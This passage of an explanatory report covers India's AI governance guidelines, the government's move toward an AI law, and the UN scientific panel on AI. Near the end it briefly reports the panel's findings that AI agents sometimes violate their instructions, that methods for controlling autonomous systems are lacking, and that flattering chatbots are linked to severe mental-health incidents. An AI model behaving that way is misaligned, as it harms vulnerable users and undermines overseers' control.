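| To prevent a repeat | General supervision by the Reserve Bank | A confidential report to the incident database |

The lender would have to answer first, because it deployed the model and the Reserve Bank supervises it. The software company's position is less clear. Under graded liability, blame would presumably shift from the company to the lender if the company had warned about irregular incomes and the lender had ignored the warning, but that principle isn't binding until a law or a regulator adopts it. The data protection act might not help her much either, because it deals with how companies collect and use personal data, and a lender can make a bad decision with properly obtained data.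 The act's rules had also not yet taken effect when the committee wrote.

Her biggest difficulty would be proving that the model was wrong. The committee lists four statutes for discrimination by AI recruitment tools, on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste atrocities, but has no similar entry for credit. The list is illustrative, so other laws may apply, though she would need a lawyer to find them. A fairness audit could supply the evidence. The Guidelines allow for additional safeguards in high-risk uses such as finance, but they don't give her a right to demand an audit.

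Even her right to complain is uncertain. The text on grievances recommends that organisations set up accessible complaints channels in several languages, while the recommendations on accountability call for the government to "mandate" them. Companies could decline to offer a voluntary channel, so this difference may matter more to someone in the tailor's position than any of the seven principles.

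### The argument for waiting

At the launch, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said the focus was on using existing laws and keeping AI centred on people, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India’s AI Governance Guidelines*. In a February 2026 explainer, the government argued that AI can drive inclusive growth and make India more competitive (Press Information Bureau, 2026).

The committee also argued that voluntary measures can change quickly as risks change and produce evidence for binding rules later, while heavy compliance duties might burden a young industry before anyone knows which duties are useful. Ravindran's watermark story supports this argument, since a rule that engineers think unworkable protects nobody. But the story is a reason to consult engineers before writing a rule, and a government can do that and still make the rule binding.

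The committee knew that companies might not adopt voluntary measures, so it proposed rewards for those that do, including government certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules. It also counted on pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings, and expected regulators to make some measures compulsory as the industry matures. These incentives could work well for a company that wants a good reputation, but they are less likely to persuade a lender that profits from a carelessly built model and whose customers rarely learn why it refused them.

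### The case for a binding law

Jeet Pattanaik wants India to pass a dedicated AI act that holds the state to the same standard as business. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that India should borrow the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act, learn from Europe's mistakes and build on its own digital public infrastructure.

The point about the state is the most damaging to the committee's approach. The Guidelines mostly treat public bodies as buyers, promoters and regulators of AI. The recommendation on police training, for example, covers investigating crimes that other people commit with AI, but not wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. The committee lists the home ministry among the agencies responsible for their own domains. A sector regulator can discipline a bank, but the home ministry can hardly be an independent check on policing.

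The news agency ANI reported that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, denied that the framework allows unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI and said it takes a proportional approach based on risk and evidence. His answer is fair for banking or telecoms, where regulators already have powers, but weaker for uses that have no independent regulator.

Some sector regulators have started to act, which is how the committee meant its approach to develop. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India released draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecoms on 30 October 2026, according to Rai (2026) in *TRAI & AI*. The securities regulator has proposed tiered guidelines, and Dewan argues in *AI Roulette* that the markets need them to gain the benefits of AI while containing its opaque and potentially catastrophic risks. Ravindran's case for sector rules looks strongest here, because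 a telecoms network and an investment adviser can fail in very different ways.

General-purpose models are harder to regulate by sector. A model that can break into any company's network doesn't belong to banking, telecoms or health, and it may do damage before anyone has put it to an approved use. Ajay Kumar's capability thresholds could cover such a model, and so could the independent checks that Ravindran and Joshi called for in September 2026. The committee had told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. Independent checks don't have to involve a licence, but Ravindran's own position had moved towards firmer control of the most capable systems.

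The committee's best defence is that it expected its work to need revising, though it misjudged how soon. It asked for regular reviews, acknowledged that autonomous agents might force a rethink, and included new laws for emerging risks and capabilities in its long-term plan.

### From guidelines towards legislation

The government has since created the coordinating body under a slightly different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). The committee had suggested that the Principal Scientific Adviser chair it and that regulators such as the Reserve Bank and the competition commission have seats. Instead, the minister for electronics and IT chairs it. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists the other members as a junior minister, senior officials and advisers, and a representative of the national security secretariat.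 It lists no sector regulators, which is an odd omission for a system that depends on them to enforce the law.

MeitY announced the expert committee, TPEC, in April 2026. It gives technical and policy advice to the group, which sets strategy, according to FinTech BizNews' *TPEC To Support India’s AI Governance Architecture* (2026). Tech Observer reports that MeitY's secretary chairs TPEC and that its members include Ravindran, Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar and representatives of three industry bodies, Nasscom, DSCI and MAIT. Its work includes tracking foreign regulation and identifying gaps in India's rules. The committee had also wanted experts in law and national security. Tech Observer names no consumer or civil-liberties group, and Google helps fund Ravindran's centre, so TPEC is likely to give more weight to industry's concerns than to those of someone refused a loan.

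The government was already using existing law more forcefully. In February 2026 it amended the IT rules to make platforms remove deepfakes and other synthetic content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). It has also proposed continuous visible labels on such content. The amendment supports the committee's view that India can impose real duties without a new act.

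Officials nevertheless began to move towards an AI law. In December 2025 the government had told parliament that India didn't need a single law across sectors at that stage. By late April 2026 officials expected the new group to push for a unified legal framework covering every AI company operating in India (Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026)). In July Krishnan said that the time had probably come for separate legislation. He wanted guardrails that didn't stifle innovation, and said that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, was now controlling access to some frontier models (IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026)).

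The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further in the autumn. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that on 8 October he promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject. Like the committee, he still wanted to combine law with technical safeguards, and he said that industry must take primary responsibility for the risks. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) pointed out that he hadn't explained why the government had changed its mind.

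The paper is late, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models for the delay, at a time of global concern about AI and encryption. Work on copyright is also behind schedule. The committee had left the question of training on copyrighted work to a separate government panel, which finished its first paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. By October 2026 the panel still hadn't prepared it, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

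These delays are especially a problem for the light approach, because its supporters promised that the government could amend laws and add duties quickly as risks appeared. So far it has done that much faster for deepfakes than for copyright or frontier models. Ravindran now sits on the committee that advises on what comes next, but the public record doesn't show whether he has pressed there for the independent checks he called for in September.

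## International rules and the UN scientific panel

India can regulate the AI that companies sell there, but it has little influence over how American and Chinese laboratories build the most capable models. Ravindran has worked on that problem through the UN and through the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. He wants countries to agree on minimum rules, though his experience at the summit suggests this would be hard.

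### How the UN set up the panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI for UN member states. World leaders agreed to create it in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly set out the panel's terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Every year the panel must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The summary should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do, and it can't cover military AI. UN News (2026) described the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

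The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, which deals with policy. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society meet there for up to two days a year. At the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, they discussed how to regulate AI when it is developing faster than the rules, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The Dialogue can't make binding rules either. Its co-chairs write a summary, and in 2027 they will ask governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may reconsider both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

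More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the final list. No country may have more than two members. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and Ravindran is the only Indian. Members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They must keep disclosing conflicts of interest, a rule that seems to cover Google's funding of CeRAI. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

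The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that 117 states voted in favour on 12 February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states neither voted nor abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions.

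### What the panel has published

The panel first met in March 2026, when Guterres told members they were in a race against time (UN News, *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’*). It then met in person in Madrid (Okic, *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*). On 1 July it published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in time for the Geneva meeting.

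The panel found that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make good rules but may get it too late to act. India's plan to collect incident reports first faces this problem.

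Keeping science separate from policy has proved difficult. The panel wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems and called a UN platform a promising place for talks between developers and governments. Both are mild policy recommendations. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, and that this is a political choice in a document meant to be neutral. He is right about the definition, which describes machines that "perceive, learn and act". But elsewhere the panel stresses that private companies decide on training data, safeguards and release, so policymakers who read beyond the definition can see who is responsible.

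### The case for shared minimum rules

Ravindran argued for global AI rules in the Indian Express in June 2026. Ease My Prep's *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI* (2026), a study aid for civil service candidates, summarises his reasoning.

He first argued that if every country writes its own rules, a company has to satisfy each set separately, which can slow innovation and lead it to operate only where the rules are friendly. Suppose, as an invented example, that approval for a medical AI tool costs $200,000 in every country. A company that expects to earn $150,000 in a small country will stay out of it. If countries accepted the results of one shared test and each asked for only $20,000 of local checks, the small country would be worth serving. For this to work, countries would have to accept each other's test results as well as agree on minimum rules, and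 any that added expensive demands of its own would bring back the problem.

He next discussed data sovereignty, the principle that a country should control the data its people produce. He argued that if governments use this principle to insist that all AI development stay within their borders, power will concentrate in the few countries that already have the infrastructure. The panel's figures support his argument. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. The United States and China also produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models.

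India's own ambitions complicate this argument. Its government wants home-grown models, and Ravindran has said that India should try to join the two leading countries. The panel gives good reasons for these ambitions, since domestic computing power gives a country more autonomy and makes it harder for a foreign supplier to threaten to cut it off. India can build its own models without contradicting his argument, as long as it doesn't force everyone else to keep their work on Indian data inside India. Most countries can't afford to build their own, and the panel suggests that they may have to pool their money, data and computing power.

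Third, Ravindran said that many Asian and African countries can't write robust AI rules and risk depending on AI that others build and govern. He calls such countries "digital colonies", his best-known phrase. He thinks globally agreed minimum rules would protect them and help them share in AI's benefits. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Leaders of some of these smaller countries share his fear. In September 2026 the prime minister of the Bahamas, Philip Davis, warned the General Assembly of "colonisation by data", and the vice-president of the Maldives asked for every country to have a voice in global rules (IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026)).

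A government with too few experts to write AI rules probably has too few to enforce them, so minimum rules would protect its people only if someone else did the checking, such as the regulator in the developer's home country or an independent international tester. Rules also wouldn't end the dependence on foreign technology. Models with downloadable weights do more to reduce it, because the developer can't take them back, and Ravindran told Singh in June that open models were a net positive for safety. The panel sees the same advantage for sovereignty but warns that users can remove the safeguards.

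Finally, he compared AI to biological and chemical weapons. Someone might misuse it to create new ones, so the world may need agreements like the treaties that govern those weapons. The existing treaties ban these weapons however they are designed, but they don't control software that could help a private group make one. Such software is also harder to control than a chemical plant, which inspectors can visit, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Global Dialogue can discuss misuse by civilians but not by armies. Ravindran has worked on military uses of AI separately, through an international commission.

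### The summit in Delhi

In an interview that Carnegie India released three days before the Indian Express article, Ravindran said he didn't think it was "a good idea to make something prescriptive at the global level". He was describing his work for the AI Impact Summit, where he chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Its members were countries and international organisations, and no companies took part. The group wrote a guidance note on the issues that every national AI policy should address, including skills and computing power as well as regulation. Twenty-two countries endorsed the note, and Ravindran said almost none of them would have if it had been prescriptive.

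This is evidence against his own proposal. If 22 countries would accept only a list of issues to consider, a larger group is unlikely to accept binding rules soon. His two positions are compatible if the minimum covers only a few dangers that cross borders, such as help with making weapons, and leaves everything else to national governments. But a minimum that narrow wouldn't prevent digital colonies. People in a country that can't regulate AI also need protection from faulty medical software and unfair loan decisions, and the minimum would leave both to their own government.

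The working group's other product, the Trusted AI Commons, may do more for such countries in the short run. It is an open collection of benchmarks, testing methods and advice for places with little money or data. India will host it, and the government's IndiaAI Mission must find an organisation to run it, according to SuperKalam's *Guardrails in AI growth to protect developing nations*. A health ministry with two technical staff could run a ready-made test that it couldn't have designed itself. Such tests are needed because, the panel found, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. But Ravindran said the Commons hadn't received enough money to develop its own tools, so for now it can only collect what others have made.

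Some Western coverage suggested that the summit had abandoned safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a shift from existential risk at the first summit, in Bletchley Park, Britain, to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. Ravindran replied that more than 60% of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That category is too broad to settle the argument, since it would include a session on affordable computing power. He also valued AI companies' promises at the summit to consider the Global South and publish figures on how people use their models. He admitted that these commitments were light, and two companies still refused to sign. He hopes the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, will put more resources behind its promises.

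### Who would accept common rules

American opposition is the largest practical obstacle. Rules that the United States rejects would not cover most of the world's frontier AI development, even if the other 192 UN member states agreed to them. Ravindran said that access to the most powerful models was becoming a matter for governments to negotiate, and suggested to Singh that India could use access to its large market as leverage. This leverage could work for products that companies want to sell in India, but it would have much less effect on what American laboratories do before a model goes on sale. Ravindran admitted that he had no good answer and was "a little lost" in international politics.

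One alternative to universal agreement is to work through smaller coalitions. At a panel on AI regulation, Bella Wilkinson argued that the present political climate rules out a global consensus, but that coalitions built around sovereignty could agree on priorities and perhaps share computing power (Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*). The 22 countries that endorsed the Delhi note are a more plausible starting point for such a coalition than the full UN membership.

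India has its own reasons to be careful about which international AI rules it asks for. SuperKalam mentions a fear, without saying whose, that global regulation could become a "non-proliferation" regime that restricts AI development to a few powerful countries, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never joined, does with weapons. Minimum rules on testing and use wouldn't have this effect, but limits on who may train the largest models could.

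Another objection is that common rules favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and lobby the people who write the rules. The panel lists regulatory capture among the dangers of concentrated AI power. But the present patchwork of rules also favours large companies, because a start-up can't comply with twenty sets of them. How much common rules favour large companies depends largely on the cost of compliance and who drafts the rules. Free tests from the Commons would reduce that cost, and keeping companies out of the Delhi working group was a sensible precaution.

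Some business leaders also want global rules. In October Sunil Mittal, chairman of the telecoms company Bharti Airtel, called for a framework like aviation's and said it would be foolish to wait for an accident (Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026)). Aviation is a better model for Ravindran's proposal than weapons treaties, because countries agree on minimum safety standards and each country's own authority applies them. His plan would also need trained inspectors like those at aviation authorities, and many governments have nobody comparable for AI.

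### Ravindran and Bengio on the same panel

Bengio is more alarmed in public than Ravindran. When the panel published its report, he said science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users. Ressa, the other co-chair, said the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high" (UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026)).

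Bengio and Ravindran had both spoken at a Delhi summit session recorded in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). Bengio argued that policymakers should pay attention to a possible catastrophe even without proof that it will happen, as they do with climate tipping points. Ravindran wanted to know what AI was doing to children and the social fabric in India, since most of the stories about such effects came from the West.

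Ravindran and Bengio disagree largely about probability. Ravindran mockingly used the figure of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and better health care could easily save more lives than that. At Hinton's 10%, the number is 800 million. Bengio only needs to show that nobody can rule out the higher figure. Ravindran needs some reason to think the risk is small, and the main one he has offered is that people can intervene at many points along the way.

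Ravindran had worked with Bengio before, as a member of the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, a research review that Bengio leads. In June, Ravindran recommended the previous edition to Singh but said he disagreed with many things in the current one, without specifying which.

Even so, Ravindran and Bengio can both support much of what the UN panel found. The panel linked chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to severe mental health incidents, including deaths, which fits Ravindran's worry about emotional dependence. It also found that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries, as he complained in Delhi. In line with Bengio's concerns, it warned that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Members can agree on all of this and still disagree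 about how much governments should spend on preventing an unproven catastrophe. The panel's scientific remit allows it to leave that question open.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so its warning of possible "catastrophic outcomes" isn't necessarily Ravindran's own view, though he did put his name to the report. Doing so is consistent with his later complaint about fear-mongering, because the report also discusses the benefits at length.

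In February, Britain's delegate urged members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Knowing where the members disagree, particularly on loss of control, would be useful because a broad consensus can hide the disagreement that governments most need to understand. On the website for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel promises briefs on fast-moving issues and another annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.
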